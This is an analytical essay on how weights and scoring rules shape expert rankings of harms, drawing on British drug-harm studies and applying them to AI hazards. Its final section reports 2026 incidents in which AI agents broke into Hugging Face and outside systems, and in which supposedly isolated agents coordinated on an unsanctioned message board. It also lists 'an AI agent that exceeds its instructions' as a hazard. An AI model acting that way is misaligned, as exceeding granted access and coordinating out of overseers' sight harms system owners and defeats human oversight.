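Adding up unweighted scores assumes that every criterion matters equally, though it looks neutral. *Multi-criteria analysis*, a British government manual, describes this as a common misuse of scores, since usually nobody has shown that the criteria do matter equally.

In 2007, dependence made up a third of the total because it had three of the nine equally weighted parameters. In 2010 it was a single criterion with a weight of 5.7 out of 100. Most of the drop comes from the new list of criteria rather than the second panel's judgement. With equal weights, each of the 16 criteria would have had 6.25, so the panel's judgement lowered dependence by only about half a point.

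The ranking also depends on the rule for combining scores. If Nutt and colleagues had ranked the drugs in their 2007 study by each drug's worst parameter score instead of its average, heroin and cocaine would have tied for first place at 3.0. Tobacco would have risen from ninth to third because it scored 2.9 for chronic harm.

That seems fairer to tobacco, but the rule has its own faults. LSD would rise from 14th place to joint ninth only because the panel gave it 2.2 for pleasure, which is hardly a harm. The rule also counts only one score per drug, so a drug that is very harmful in one way ranks level with a drug that is just as harmful in each of six ways.

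### When equal weights work well

The best-known defence of equal weights is *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), by the psychologist Robyn Dawes. Dawes studied cases where people predicted an outcome from several pieces of information, such as a student's later grades from test scores and ratings by other students. He compared people's predictions with those of formulas that simply added up the same information. The table shows how strongly each method's predictions correlated with the actual outcomes.

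| What was predicted | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether patients were neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

Equal weights beat the human judges every time. Even random weights beat them, slightly for the patients and by a wide margin for the students, as long as each piece of information counted in the right direction. Dawes's explanation is that people are good at choosing what to look at but bad at combining it. Calculating the best weights from data takes perhaps 15 or 20 cases for each piece of information. With fewer cases, equal weights often predict better.

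This is encouraging for a panel that can't agree on weights, but it depends on three conditions. The scores must be on comparable scales, because adding a test score of 680 to a grade average of 3.7 makes no sense. The panel must know which direction is worse on each criterion. And items that score high on one criterion shouldn't tend to score low on another.

AI hazards may well fail the last condition, since the most severe ones are often the least likely. Dawes points out that if two criteria $X$ and $Y$ are uncorrelated, the totals $X + 2Y$ and $2X + Y$ have a correlation of 0.80, so it hardly matters which criterion gets the double weight. But if $X$ and $Y$ have a correlation of −0.8 and equal spread, the correlation between the two totals is zero, so doubling one weight instead of the other would give an unrelated ranking.

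A harm ranking also has no later outcome to check it against. The students in Dawes's examples later got grades, so he could show which weights had best predicted those grades. Nobody can measure a hazard's "overall harm" independently of the weights, because they are part of its definition. Equal weights are therefore reasonable for a first look at a list, or as a compromise when people can't agree, but Dawes's results don't show that they are right for ranking harms.

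### Swing weighting step by step

The 2010 panel used swing weighting, which sets a criterion's weight by how much the step from no harm to the worst harm on its scale matters, compared with the same step on other scales. This step is the "swing". Once the panel had scored the drugs, it set the weights as follows:

1. Within each group of criteria, the panel chose the one whose swing from 0 to 100 mattered most and gave that criterion a provisional weight of 100.
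2. It compared every other swing in the group with that one. A swing that mattered half as much would get 50.
3. It compared the leading criteria of the different groups with one another, which put all the weights on a common scale.
4. A computer rescaled the weights to add up to 100 while keeping their ratios.

Nutt and colleagues illustrate this with their two criteria for deaths among users, drug-related mortality (such as road accidents) and drug-specific mortality (from the drug's own toxicity). The panel judged that drug-related mortality had the largest swing of the four criteria for physical harm to users, so it got 100. The swing in drug-specific mortality was 80 per cent as large, so it got 80. After the rescaling, these became 6.4 and 5.1, which keeps the ratio, since 6.4 × 0.8 ≈ 5.1. (One sentence in the paper applies the 0.8 to the wrong criterion, but the published weights show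 which way round it was.)

The computer then multiplied each score by its weight and added up the results:

$$\text{total harm} = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots + w_{16} s_{16}$$

Here each $s$ is a drug's score from 0 to 100, and each $w$ is a weight. The 16 weights are written as fractions that add up to 1. Heroin scored 100 for drug-specific mortality, which has a weight of 0.051, so this criterion added 0.051 × 100 = 5.1 points to heroin's total of 55.

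The facilitator asked the panel how big the difference in harm was between 0 and 100, and "how much do you care about that difference?" People easily confuse this difference, called a swing, with importance. Almost anyone would say deaths are more important than money, but the weight depends on the swing. British Treasury guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), gives the example of a family buying a car. Safety is very important to them, but if all the cars on their list are about equally safe, it can't help them choose and should get a low weight.

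If a bank ranks ten kinds of AI fraud and none of them is likely to kill anyone, deaths should get a weight close to zero in that ranking, however much the bank cares about them. A panel ranking fraud alongside biological weapons would need to give deaths a very high weight, so nobody should copy weights from one list to another.

### The 2010 weights and results

The table gives all 16 weights from 2010.

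| Harm to users | Weight | Harm to others | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-related mortality | 6.4 | Economic cost | 12.8 |
| Dependence | 5.7 | Injury | 11.5 |
| Drug-specific mental impairment | 5.7 | Crime | 10.2 |
| Drug-related mental impairment | 5.7 | Family adversities | 8.9 |
| Drug-specific mortality | 5.1 | Environmental damage | 3.8 |
| Loss of tangibles, such as income or housing | 4.5 | International damage | 3.8 |
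| Loss of relationships | 4.5 | Damage to the community | 3.2 |
| Drug-specific physical damage | 4.1 | | |
| Drug-related physical damage | 4.1 | | |

Economic cost got exactly twice the weight of drug-related mortality. The weights compare particular swings, so this doesn't mean that the panel valued money above lives. But it is hard to say which swings the panel compared, because economic cost was a cost to the whole country, whereas the paper describes the criteria for users as harm to an individual. Some members may have compared billions of pounds with the shortening of one user's life, while others may have multiplied that harm by the number of users.

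With these weights, alcohol came first, and only eight of the 20 drugs scored 20 or more. The next table splits the totals for the top four into harm to users (at most 46 points) and harm to others (at most 54).

| Drug | From harm to users | From harm to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 26 | 46 | 72 |
| Heroin | 34 | 21 | 55 |
| Crack | 37 | 17 | 54 |
| Methamphetamine | 32 | 1 | 33 |

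Alcohol ranked first because of its harm to others, where it scored more than twice as much as any other drug. It ranked fourth for harm to users. A doctor who advises patients about their own health could therefore reasonably put crack first, while a police chief who cares mainly about harm to others would put alcohol even further ahead. Nutt said in Imperial College London's *Alcohol most harmful drug based on multicriteria analysis* (2010) that a new legal classification would depend on which of these harms people wanted to reduce.

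### How far the weights had to move

Nutt and colleagues varied the weights in a sensitivity analysis and reported how large a change would remove alcohol from first place.

| Change in weight | New first place |
|---|---|
| Either mortality criterion up by more than 15 points | Heroin |
| Drug-specific physical damage up from about 4 to just over 70 | Tobacco |
| All harm to users up from 46 to nearly 70 | Crack |

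The last result is easy to check from the published figures. Alcohol got 26 of a possible 46 points for harm to users, which is 56.5 per cent, and 46 of 54 for harm to others, which is 85.2 per cent. Crack got 80.4 and 31.5 per cent. If $w$ is the share of the weight that goes to harm to users, the two drugs tie when

$$56.5w + 85.2(1 - w) = 80.4w + 31.5(1 - w)$$

which gives $w \approx 0.69$.

"Drug harms in the UK" concluded that the model was very stable, and small disagreements within the panel wouldn't have changed which drug ranked first. But a change of 15 points is less extreme than it sounds, because the two mortality criteria together carried only 11.5 per cent of the weight. Raising the weight on drug-specific mortality from 5.1 to 20.1, and shrinking the other weights in proportion, would give deaths among users about a quarter of the total. Many sensible people might want at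 least that much weight on deaths, and a little more could put heroin first.

First place was more secure in the American study, where fentanyl stayed first even when harm to users got no weight. British Treasury guidance gives an example of a much less secure lead, using four invented policy options. Option A leads option C by 85 points to 78.5, but raising one weight from 50 to 60 per cent and lowering two others by five percentage points each puts C ahead by 83 to 82.5. In such a case it makes more sense to report a tie than a winner.

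Adjusting a single weight may also change the ranking less than people expect, because it affects every item that scores high on that criterion. In the British manual's running example, a father wants his family to choose a particular toaster because it toasts evenly. His daughter doubles the weight on evenness, but another toaster with the same top rating for evenness gains just as much and stays ahead.

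### Why the worst item on the list matters

In the 2010 study, a score of 100 went to the most harmful drug on the list. A weight therefore applies only to that list, and adding a much more harmful item changes what the weight means.

Suppose a panel scores AI hazards for deaths and for money lost. The deadliest hazard on the list would kill 10,000 people, and the most expensive would cost $100 billion. The panel thinks 10,000 deaths matter as much as a $100 billion loss, so each criterion gets a weight of 50. A hospital attack that kills 1,000 people scores 10 out of 100 for deaths, which adds 5 points to its total. A fraud that costs $10 billion scores 10 for money lost, which also adds 5 points.

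Now somebody adds a hazard that could kill all 8 billion people alive. If the organisers give it 100 for deaths and keep the old weights, the hospital attack's score for deaths falls from 10 to 0.0000125. The attack now ranks far below the fraud, although neither has changed. To value each death as before, the organisers would have to give deaths 800,000 times the weight of money. Money would then carry about 0.0001 per cent of the total weight, and the ranking would in effect be by deaths alone.

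The British manual's simpler solution is to give the new item a score above 100 and leave the weights unchanged. Extinction would score 80 million for deaths, and every other hazard would keep its old total. The calculation works if the last death matters as much as the first. Some people think extinction is much worse than the sum of its deaths, because it also prevents all future lives. The panel set its weight while thinking about 10,000 deaths, so its members need to judge the new swing before anyone uses the result. A logarithmic scale would keep the numbers manageable, but the panel would still have to decide how much each tenfold step matters.

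Organisers can avoid some of this by fixing the ends of the scale in advance, for example by setting 100 to mean a million deaths even if no hazard on the list reaches it. New hazards are then easier to add. But the manual notes that experts find it harder to weigh a swing when its top end doesn't correspond to a real item. It may be more practical to rank extinction-level hazards separately, because a ranking that includes them alongside fraud will mostly reflect one very uncertain probability.

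The same issue makes it hard to compare weights between countries. Drug-specific mortality had a weight of 5.1 in Britain and 8.1 in America. But the British panel scored heroin at 100 and the American panel scored fentanyl at 100, so the Americans were weighing a different and probably larger swing.

### Who should set the weights

Nutt and colleagues accept that nobody can check weights against objective data, but they think a group of experts working towards consensus should set them. They also planned to try the exercise with other panels and with members of the public. Broman describes weighting as "exclusively a matter of judgment" and calls for a public consultation, since politicians, police officers and people who use drugs might choose different weights.

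The case for having experts set the weights is that they understand the swings. Somebody who doesn't know what a week without electricity does to a city can't say how much it matters compared with a stolen database. But this knowledge doesn't give experts special authority over values. Two virologists may agree on how many people a pathogen would kill and still disagree about how much privacy people should give up to prevent those deaths.

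Officials have a better claim to set the weights if they will act on the ranking, because voters or courts can hold them responsible. The British manual calls whose preferences count an "ultimately political" question. In its procedure, everyone first writes down a weight without discussion. The group then sees all the weights, and the people who gave the highest and lowest explain their reasons. Finally, the decision maker or a few people representing them set the weight.

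Members of the public would bear most of the harm, so they have a strong claim too. The better way to consult them is to bring together a varied group for a weekend, have experts explain what the worst outcome on each scale would look like, and then ask about the swings. A quick opinion poll would be a poor alternative, since people would probably say how important each harm is in general.

A dispute in Denver shows how to divide the work between policymakers and experts. In 1974 the city's police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, and civil liberties groups and others objected. According to Dawes, both sides argued about particular bullets, so policymakers and ballistics experts ended up doing each other's jobs. The researchers Hammond and Adelman separated the two jobs. Policymakers named what mattered to them: stopping an attacker from firing back, avoiding serious injury and avoiding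 harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then scored the bullets. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal ones. This led to a bullet that stopped attackers better than the existing one and was less likely to injure people, and the city council accepted it.

Even here, the equal weights had the hidden effect of making safety count for two-thirds of the total, because the scores for serious injury and for harm to bystanders were almost identical. The city was also lucky that the new bullet was better than the old one in every respect, so nobody had to accept a loss. A ranking of AI hazards can't please everyone in this way, because moving one hazard up moves another down.

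For AI, the Denver division still seems right. Experts should score the hazards, and the public body that will use the ranking should set the weights after hearing from the public. A company that runs the exercise for its own use will have to choose the weights itself. Because it has an interest in giving low weights to the harms its products cause, it should publish its weights so that others can try different ones. When people can't agree on the weights, the manual suggests keeping two or more sets. If the same hazard comes first under all of them, they don't need to settle the disagreement.

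### Five AI hazards under different weights

An invented example shows how much the weights can matter. A panel scores five hazards from 0 to 3 on five criteria. Severity is the harm a single event would do, and likelihood is the chance of such an event in the next three years. Breadth is the share of the population that encounters the hazard in an ordinary year. Irreversibility is how hard the damage is to undo, and dependence is how strongly people tend to keep using the AI despite harm. The last two columns give each hazard's average score, first with equal weights and then with weights of 40, 20, 10, 25 and 5 per cent for the criteria in that order.

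| Hazard | Severity | Likelihood | Breadth | Irreversibility | Dependence | Equal weights | Chosen weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a biological weapon | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.40 | 2.15 |
| Cyberattack on infrastructure | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.20 | 1.55 |
| Mass fraud | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1.60 | 1.55 |
| AI agent that exceeds its instructions | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.60 | 1.85 |
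| User reliance on AI | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2.20 | 1.70 |

For weapon help, the chosen weights give

$$0.40 \times 3 + 0.20 \times 1 + 0.10 \times 0 + 0.25 \times 3 + 0.05 \times 0 = 2.15$$

With the same scores, switching from equal weights to the chosen weights moves weapon help from fourth to first and user reliance from first to third.

Severity and likelihood add up to 4 for every hazard in the table, so with equal weights they have no combined effect on the ranking. Breadth, irreversibility and dependence alone decide the order. Breadth also nearly duplicates likelihood (their correlation is 0.98), so hazards that people encounter frequently get credit for this twice.

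Dependence helps user reliance but doesn't fully explain its lead. If dependence got only the 5.7 per cent it had in the 2010 study, and the other four criteria shared the rest equally, user reliance would still come first and weapon help would still come fourth. (Dependence probably shouldn't be in this sum at all, since it mostly increases harm by making people use a harmful product for longer.)

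Some pairs of hazards can be compared without weights. The agent hazard scores at least as high as the cyberattack on every criterion, so no choice of weights can rank it lower. User reliance likewise never ranks below mass fraud. Such pairs are worth identifying first, because people who disagree about values can still accept their order.

The weighted sum has a deeper problem, because likelihood and severity should be multiplied. A harmless event doesn't become a serious hazard by being certain. To multiply them, the organisers have to know how much each point is worth. If a point of severity means ten times the loss and a point of likelihood means ten times the chance, then

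$$\text{expected loss} \propto 10^{\text{severity}} \times 10^{\text{likelihood}} = 10^{4}$$

for all five hazards, and they tie.

If each extra point of severity multiplies the loss by 1,000, weapon help has a relative expected loss of 1,000³ × 10, or 10 billion. The cyberattack and the agent hazard have 100 million each, and fraud and reliance have one million each. Weapon help now leads by a factor of 100, although the weights and scores are the same.

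A factor of ten is too small for severity. If 1 stands for a family losing $10,000 to fraud, 3 would stand for a loss of only $1 million, which is far too low for a biological weapon. Even with a factor of 1,000, it would stand for $10 billion. The likelihood scale has the same fault. Fraud happens many thousands of times a year, and two tenfold steps can't express how much more common it is than a biological attack. Neither factor is a safe default, so for severity and likelihood the panel should estimate losses and numbers of events directly, and use weights only to compare kinds of harm that nobody can put in the same units.

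### Reporting a range of ranks

Readers can't see any of this in a single ranking. A computer can instead try thousands of sets of weights and count how often each hazard takes each place. Dawes and a colleague ran a similar test, trying 10,000 sets of random weights on each of his examples.

The computer can draw five random weights that add up to 100 by picking four random numbers between 0 and 100 and sorting them. The weights are the gaps between 0, the four sorted numbers and 100. For example, the numbers 12, 30, 55 and 80 give weights of 12, 18, 25, 25 and 20. The computer ranks the hazards with these weights, records each hazard's place and starts again.

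The shares for the five invented hazards can be calculated exactly. A simulation with 10,000 sets should come within about one percentage point of the exact values.

| Hazard | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Ranks covering at least 90% of sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon help | 22% | 8% | 14% | 20% | 36% | 1 to 5 |
| Cyberattack | 0% | 0% | 4% | 49% | 47% | 4 to 5 |
| Mass fraud | 0% | 45% | 14% | 24% | 17% | 2 to 5 |
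| Agent that exceeds its instructions | 0% | 41% | 56% | 3% | 0% | 2 to 3 |
| User reliance | 78% | 6% | 12% | 4% | 0% | 1 to 3 |

This is far more informative than either of the two rankings. The agent hazard is nearly always second or third, whatever people value, and can never come first on its own. Weapon help can take any place, depending almost entirely on the weights. First place always goes to weapon help or user reliance, depending mainly on the combined weight of severity and irreversibility. User reliance comes first if that combined weight is below 50 per cent, and weapon help comes first if it is above 60 per cent. In between, the result depends on the other weights. A panel that knows this can spend its time deciding what the combined weight should be.

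The 78 per cent in the table is the share of random weightings that put user reliance first, not the probability that it is the worst hazard. The random weights average 20 per cent for each criterion, so the method has the same bias as equal weights. User reliance does well partly because three of the five criteria favour it. If the organisers had split severity into deaths, injuries and economic damage, weapon help would probably have come first much more often.

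The panel can reduce this bias by agreeing on the order of the weights, which is much easier than agreeing on exact numbers. Suppose the panel agrees that severity matters most, followed by irreversibility, likelihood, breadth and dependence. The computer draws random weights as before, but always gives the largest to severity, the next largest to irreversibility and so on. Weapon help then comes first in about 94 per cent of the sets of weights, instead of 22 per cent. People who would not agree to give severity 40 per cent of the total weight might still accept this result, because it holds for almost any weights in that order.

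The organisers should vary the scores as well, since a range based only on weights treats every score as certain. In each round, the computer can pick one expert's scores at random for each hazard and combine them with a new set of weights. If the ranges become much wider, the panel needs better evidence about the hazards. If they hardly change, most of the disagreement is about values, which more research on the hazards is unlikely to settle.

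## Using and updating a ranking

Users of a ranking still have to decide what to do, even if the ranking stays the same under every reasonable set of weights. A government may be deciding whether to restrict a model, and a company may be deciding where to spend next year's safety budget. In 2011, drug researchers debated in the journal *Addiction* how far a harm ranking helps with such decisions.

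### Why a perfect ranking does not settle policy

Caulkins and colleagues argued that even perfect figures for the total harm each drug does would not justify banning every drug above some level of harm. A government has to choose between policies, such as banning cocaine or allowing it, rather than between cocaine and amphetamine, as a drug user might. It therefore needs to know how much each policy would change the total harm.

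Alcohol came first in the 2010 ranking. Caulkins and colleagues wrote that if a genie offered to remove all the harm done by one drug, alcohol might be the right drug to name. But a ban would leave some of the harm in place and could add more, as Prohibition did in the United States in the 1920s by leading to gang violence. Saudi Arabia bans alcohol today without that problem, so the effects of a law also depend on the country. They depend on the number of existing users too. A ban on GHB is fairly easy to maintain because few people use or sell it, but a new ban on alcohol would be harder to maintain because tens of millions of people already drink.

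The harm a drug does also depends on the law. Methamphetamine causes pollution because people make it in small, primitive laboratories, which would disappear if the drug were legal. And a banned drug may do little harm because the ban keeps people from using it. So if a legal drug does more harm than an illegal one, that doesn't show that the law is wrong about either.

The order of the drugs can depend on the policy being considered. Caulkins and colleagues argued that legalising cocaine in the United States would reduce violence in Mexico more than legalising marijuana would. If the United States only stopped punishing users and kept the supply illegal, marijuana would be the better choice, because more Americans might grow their own. Doing the same for cocaine would increase demand for smuggled cocaine.

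AI hazards have the same problem. Suppose a pathway to a biological weapon ranks tenth because developers closely monitor their models for requests related to it. A company that cut the monitoring because of the low rank would remove the reason for that rank.

### A table of harms and the replies to it

Caulkins and colleagues proposed replacing the ranking with a table they called a harm matrix. It has a column for each kind of harm and a row for each drug in a particular setting, with no overall score. A minister could see from it that heroin kills many people by overdose but does little damage to organs, while tobacco kills very few by overdose but hundreds of thousands through lung cancer and heart disease. For a decision about the law, each drug needs at least two rows, one for its harms under the present law and one for those projected under a different law. They didn't expect the table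 to settle the decision, because people would still disagree about values.

*Revisiting the David Nutt debate* (Medical Xpress, 2011) summarises replies from several countries published in *Addiction*. Nutt accepted that the 2007 scale was imperfect but called it "good enough to be useful". He pointed out that every legal classification already reduces a drug's harms to a single point on a scale, so politicians are used to working with such estimates.

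That is a good answer to the complaint that one number hides too much, since a minister has to put ecstasy in some class or leave it unclassified. It doesn't answer the objection about policies, because a minister could know exactly how harmful ecstasy is and still not know what moving it to another class would do.

Benedikt Fischer and Perry Kendall defended the ranking on practical grounds, arguing that governments were ignoring the evidence altogether and would ignore a more complicated ranking too. Ingeborg Rossow thought publicity for the ranking might correct the public's belief that illegal drugs are a bigger problem than alcohol. Robin Room wanted the debate to focus on the official drug schedules, which rest on international treaties from 1961 and 1971. Caulkins and colleagues replied that any trouble the public has with several scales at once is "a hurdle to overcome".

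The case for a flawed ranking is weaker if governments already classify most drugs sensibly without one. *Scheduling of Newly Emerging Drugs* (Coulson and Caulkins, 2012) reviewed decisions on 63 substances that had appeared since 1971. It found at most seven possible errors in the American decisions, and broadly similar results in other countries. Coulson and Caulkins had both already criticised the ranking, and they judged decisions under the drug treaties, which do not count recreational benefits. Still, the review suggests that a ranking is more useful for drawing attention to a neglected harm, such as alcohol's, than for deciding the legal status of each new drug.

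### Scoring policies instead of drugs

Nutt and Phillips later helped run an exercise that comes much closer to answering the objection. In *A new approach to formulating and appraising drug policy* (2018), Rogeberg, Bergsvik and colleagues kept the MCDA method but scored policies instead of drugs. Their panel met in September 2015 and January 2016 and compared four policies: absolute prohibition, decriminalisation, state control and a free market.

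The panel used 27 criteria, which covered the harms of drug use, harms that laws can cause (such as criminal records for users), and benefits such as well-being and tax revenue. On each criterion the best policy scored 100 and the worst 0. The panel then set swing weights, as in 2010. It scored alcohol at both meetings, the second time without referring to the first scores.

| Policy for alcohol | First meeting | Second meeting |
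|---|---|---|
| State control | 77 | 76 |
| Decriminalisation | 55 | 51 |
| Free market | 35 | 43 |
| Absolute prohibition | 40 | 41 |

State control ranked first by a wide margin both times, though the bottom two policies swapped places. The panel expected prohibition to reduce drinking, so prohibition scored better than state control on harm to users and harm to others. But its lower scores on other criteria outweighed this advantage, especially those for the criminalisation of users, lost state revenue, the growth of a criminal industry and damage to communities. A person can therefore accept that alcohol is the most harmful drug and still oppose banning it. Prohibition would have ranked first if the panel had raised the weight on health from 28 to 80.

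One criterion also covered switching between drugs, for example when a ban on cannabis leads people to use more dangerous synthetic versions. State control ranked first for cannabis too. But the panel used a separate scale for each drug, so its scores can't show which drug's laws a government should reform first.

Rogeberg and colleagues called their group a "convenience panel". One member worked for a charity that campaigns for the legal regulation of drugs. The scores also mixed facts with values, so two experts who scored a policy differently might have disagreed about its effects or about how much those effects mattered. Rogeberg and colleagues suggest first writing down the likely effects of each policy and then asking different groups to judge them. *Assessing options for cannabis law reform* by Wilkins, Rychert and colleagues also applies MCDA to policies, with stakeholders in New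 Zealand.

A panel on AI could score policies in the same way, for example by comparing open release of a model, access for verified customers and no release. But it would need a new exercise for every decision and would have to forecast the effects of untried rules. Ranking hazards takes less work and can help to decide which policies to examine first.

### What happened to the drug ranking in British politics

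By 2008 Nutt chaired the ACMD, the council that advises British ministers on drugs. That year the council recommended leaving cannabis in class C. Jacqui Smith, then home secretary, accepted all 21 of its recommendations except those on classification, and cannabis returned to class B in January 2009. Smith cited public perception, policing and the need to "err on the side of caution". The government also kept ecstasy in class A, although the council had recommended class B.

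*Estimating drug harms* (Nutt, 2009), a lecture at King's College London, described a poll of 1,003 people that the council had commissioned. In the poll, 58 per cent wanted cannabis in class A or B, but 68 per cent wanted the maximum penalty for possession to stay at the class C level of two years, or wanted no penalty. Nutt concluded that people wanted deterrence without punishment. A class couldn't provide this, because it set the penalties for a drug as well as serving as a warning about it.

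Nobody had good evidence on whether a higher class would deter people from using cannabis, so neither side could have filled in the second row of a harm matrix. Jones (2009), a member of parliament who was criticising the government's decision, pointed out in *Scientific Advice and Government* that cannabis use among 16- to 24-year-olds had fallen from 25.3 per cent in 2003/04 to 18 per cent in 2007/08, mostly while the drug was in class C. Nutt was more cautious in the lecture, saying that the fall might have had nothing to do with the class and that the government did not routinely study the effects of reclassification.

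Nutt had already angered ministers early in 2009 by comparing the risks of ecstasy with those of horse riding. Alan Johnson, who succeeded Smith, called this a political point. He replied that few children in his constituency were in danger of falling off a horse, while thousands were at risk from drug addiction, according to the Institute of Alcohol Studies' *Prof David Nutt sacked from Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs*. Nutt had compared harm per use and Johnson meant total harm, so both could have been right.

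Johnson dismissed Nutt on 30 October 2009, after an edited version of the lecture came out. *Outrage over drug adviser's dismissal* (Corbyn, 2009) quotes Johnson's explanation that Nutt "cannot be both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy". Nutt replied that a committee isn't independent if a minister can dismiss its members at will. Two members resigned in protest, including Leslie King, a co-author of the 2007 study.

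The dismissal also had defenders. The Conservative opposition said it should have come sooner. Civitas' *Was Alan Johnson Right to Call for Professor Nutt’s Resignation?* (2009) rejected complaints that the dismissal suppressed free speech and would deter other scientists from advising the government. Gossop and Hall's *Clashes between the government and its expert advisers* (2009) noted that British ministers are not obliged to follow expert advice.

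Ministers were entitled to consider more than harm, but the classes are supposed to reflect harm. When a minister raises a drug's class for other reasons, people may wrongly conclude that the drug has been found to be more dangerous. Johnson later agreed to send the council written reasons whenever he rejected its advice, which at least makes it clear where his decisions differ from that advice. Nutt then chaired an independent committee, launched in January 2010, whose members helped produce the 2010 ranking.

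The ranking seems to have influenced methods more than laws. Cannabis, for example, is still in class B in the UK, but according to the University of Bristol's *Innovative approach to assessing drug harms has major impact on government policy*, the ACMD adopted an MCDA tool in 2009 and the Dutch health ministry commissioned its own ranking. The university wrote this account to show the influence of its research, so it had a reason to exaggerate.

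An AI panel could face a similar conflict if it ranked a company's main product first. Before scoring starts, the organisers should get written agreement that the panel can publish its results and that nobody can remove members because of their scores. The company or government should be free to depart from the ranking if it publishes its reasons.

### One misuse pathway under two rules

A harm table for AI can use the same two rows. In this invented example, criminals use a frontier model to find software flaws in hospital networks and then demand a ransom. Currently, the model refuses obvious requests for attacks. Under the stricter rule, only verified security staff can use it to search for flaws. All figures are for one year.

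| Setting | Attacks with the model | Attacks by other routes | Money lost | Deaths | Cost of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present safeguards | 40 | 60 | $500 million | 20 | None |
| Stricter rule | 10 | 80 | $450 million | 18 | $15 million |

The stricter rule stops 30 of the 40 attacks that use the model, but 15 of those 30 then succeed by another route. Five more attacks succeed because hospital staff have to wait for verification and so find the flaws in their own systems later. The total falls from 100 attacks to 90. A ranking would attribute 40 attacks to this pathway, four times the 10 that the rule prevents.

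At an estimated $5 million per attack, the rule saves $50 million and costs $15 million. If each attack actually cost $1 million, the rule would save $10 million, less than it costs, and the decision would depend on the two lives it saves. People who disagree about the rule can see which estimate they disagree about.

Experts can check the first row against recorded attacks, but the second row is a forecast. The organisers should ask separately how many attackers would switch and how much the rule would slow defenders, because different people know about each. If the developer adopts the rule, the organisers can compare the forecast with what happens. A developer thinking of relaxing its safeguards would need a third row, showing the harm without them.

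The "pragmatic mitigations" scenario that Saeri and colleagues used can't serve as a second row, because it didn't specify a rule.

### Where to spend effort

Saeri and colleagues cite the risk-management standard ISO 31000 as advising organisations to prioritise risks by their impact and likelihood, and then to allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. Following this rule can waste a lot of money. Suppose engineered pandemics have an expected cost of $10 billion a year and AI fraud costs $500 million. The rule would give pandemics 20 times as much money. But if another $10 million could reduce either the expected harm from pandemics by 0.1 per cent or that from fraud by 20 per cent, spending it on pandemics would prevent $10 million of expected harm, while spending it on fraud would prevent $100 million.

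A different measure could reverse this. If spending $10 million on checking orders for synthetic DNA cut the pandemic risk by 2 per cent, it would prevent $200 million of expected harm, twice as much as the spending on fraud would prevent. The organisers therefore need an estimate for each measure as well as each hazard. Ziosi and colleagues describe risk management as a way to allocate resources by ranking efforts to reduce risk, which is closer to what a budget holder needs than a ranking of hazards. When nobody knows how to reduce the worst hazard, looking for a way may still be the best use of the money.

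The council's work on cannabis included an estimate of this kind. According to Nutt, preventing one episode of schizophrenia would require stopping about 5,000 men aged 20 to 25 from ever using the drug. Schizophrenia is a severe illness, but the figure suggests that reducing cannabis use would be a very inefficient way to prevent it.

### Rankings and capability thresholds

AI developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, such as the "High" and "Critical" levels in OpenAI's framework. They commit in advance to apply certain safeguards if a model reaches a given threshold. When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the safeguards for that level applied regardless of where a panel would have ranked hacking among AI hazards.

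A ranking of total harm can help a company decide which capabilities need a threshold first, but it can't replace the thresholds. Some hazard always ranks first, even if every hazard on the list is trivial, and a hazard's rank can fall just because another hazard got worse. A model, however, might cross all of a company's thresholds or none. Thresholds also don't require anyone to decide how many stolen records are as bad as one death. But a ranking can reveal harm that thresholds miss, since a capability just below its threshold triggers no action even if millions of people use the model and the total harm is large.

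### How much to publish

A panel that scores the specific misuse pathways recommended here can't safely publish all its data. A list of pathways might help an attacker, especially if it gives the chance that each one succeeds, whereas a drug dealer learns nothing new from a list of drugs. Saeri and colleagues could safely publish all their data because their 24 categories are so broad.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Gossop and Hall recall the British dispute over BSE (mad cow disease), in which ministers discounted expert advice that the disease might spread to humans. The official inquiry later recommended that expert committees publish both their advice and their reasoning. If an AI panel publishes only its final ranking, outsiders can't check it for mistakes or bias.

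Some parts of a score would help an attacker more than others. Everybody knows that a pandemic could kill millions, so estimates of severity are mostly safe to publish, as are the criteria, the weights and the experts' interests. Estimates of the chance that a particular attack gets past a particular safeguard are much more sensitive. As a reasonable compromise, the panel can publish scores for groups of pathways, such as "ransom attacks on hospitals", and give the details only to the developers, regulators and defenders who can act on them. Once a developer has fixed a weakness, the panel can release the details if they wouldn't help with other attacks.

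The organisers can also publish a cryptographic hash of the confidential record with the ranking. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone edits even one character. If the organisers release the record years later, anyone can recalculate the hash and compare it with the published one. A match proves only that the file is unchanged, so some independent reviewers still need to read the confidential scores.

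### When to score again

The experts in the Delphi study gave their last ratings in November 2025, and the results came out in June 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test. METR's independent investigation, published in August 2026, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic then disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems, and described the cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026).

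AI agents also quickly got better at handling unfamiliar situations. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a test in which an agent must explore abstract, game-like environments and work out the goal without instructions. Humans could solve every environment, but the best AI systems scored below 1 per cent in March 2026. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

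A panel that finished scoring in November 2025 could have used any of these rules for updating its ranking.

| Rule | What would have happened in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Review every year | New scores in November, four months after the Hugging Face break-in |
| Review every six months | A review in May, too early for the break-ins, and another in November |
| Rescore after a serious incident | New scores soon after the July break-in and again after Anthropic's disclosures |
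| Rescore when a model reaches 50 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 | New scores by November at the latest |

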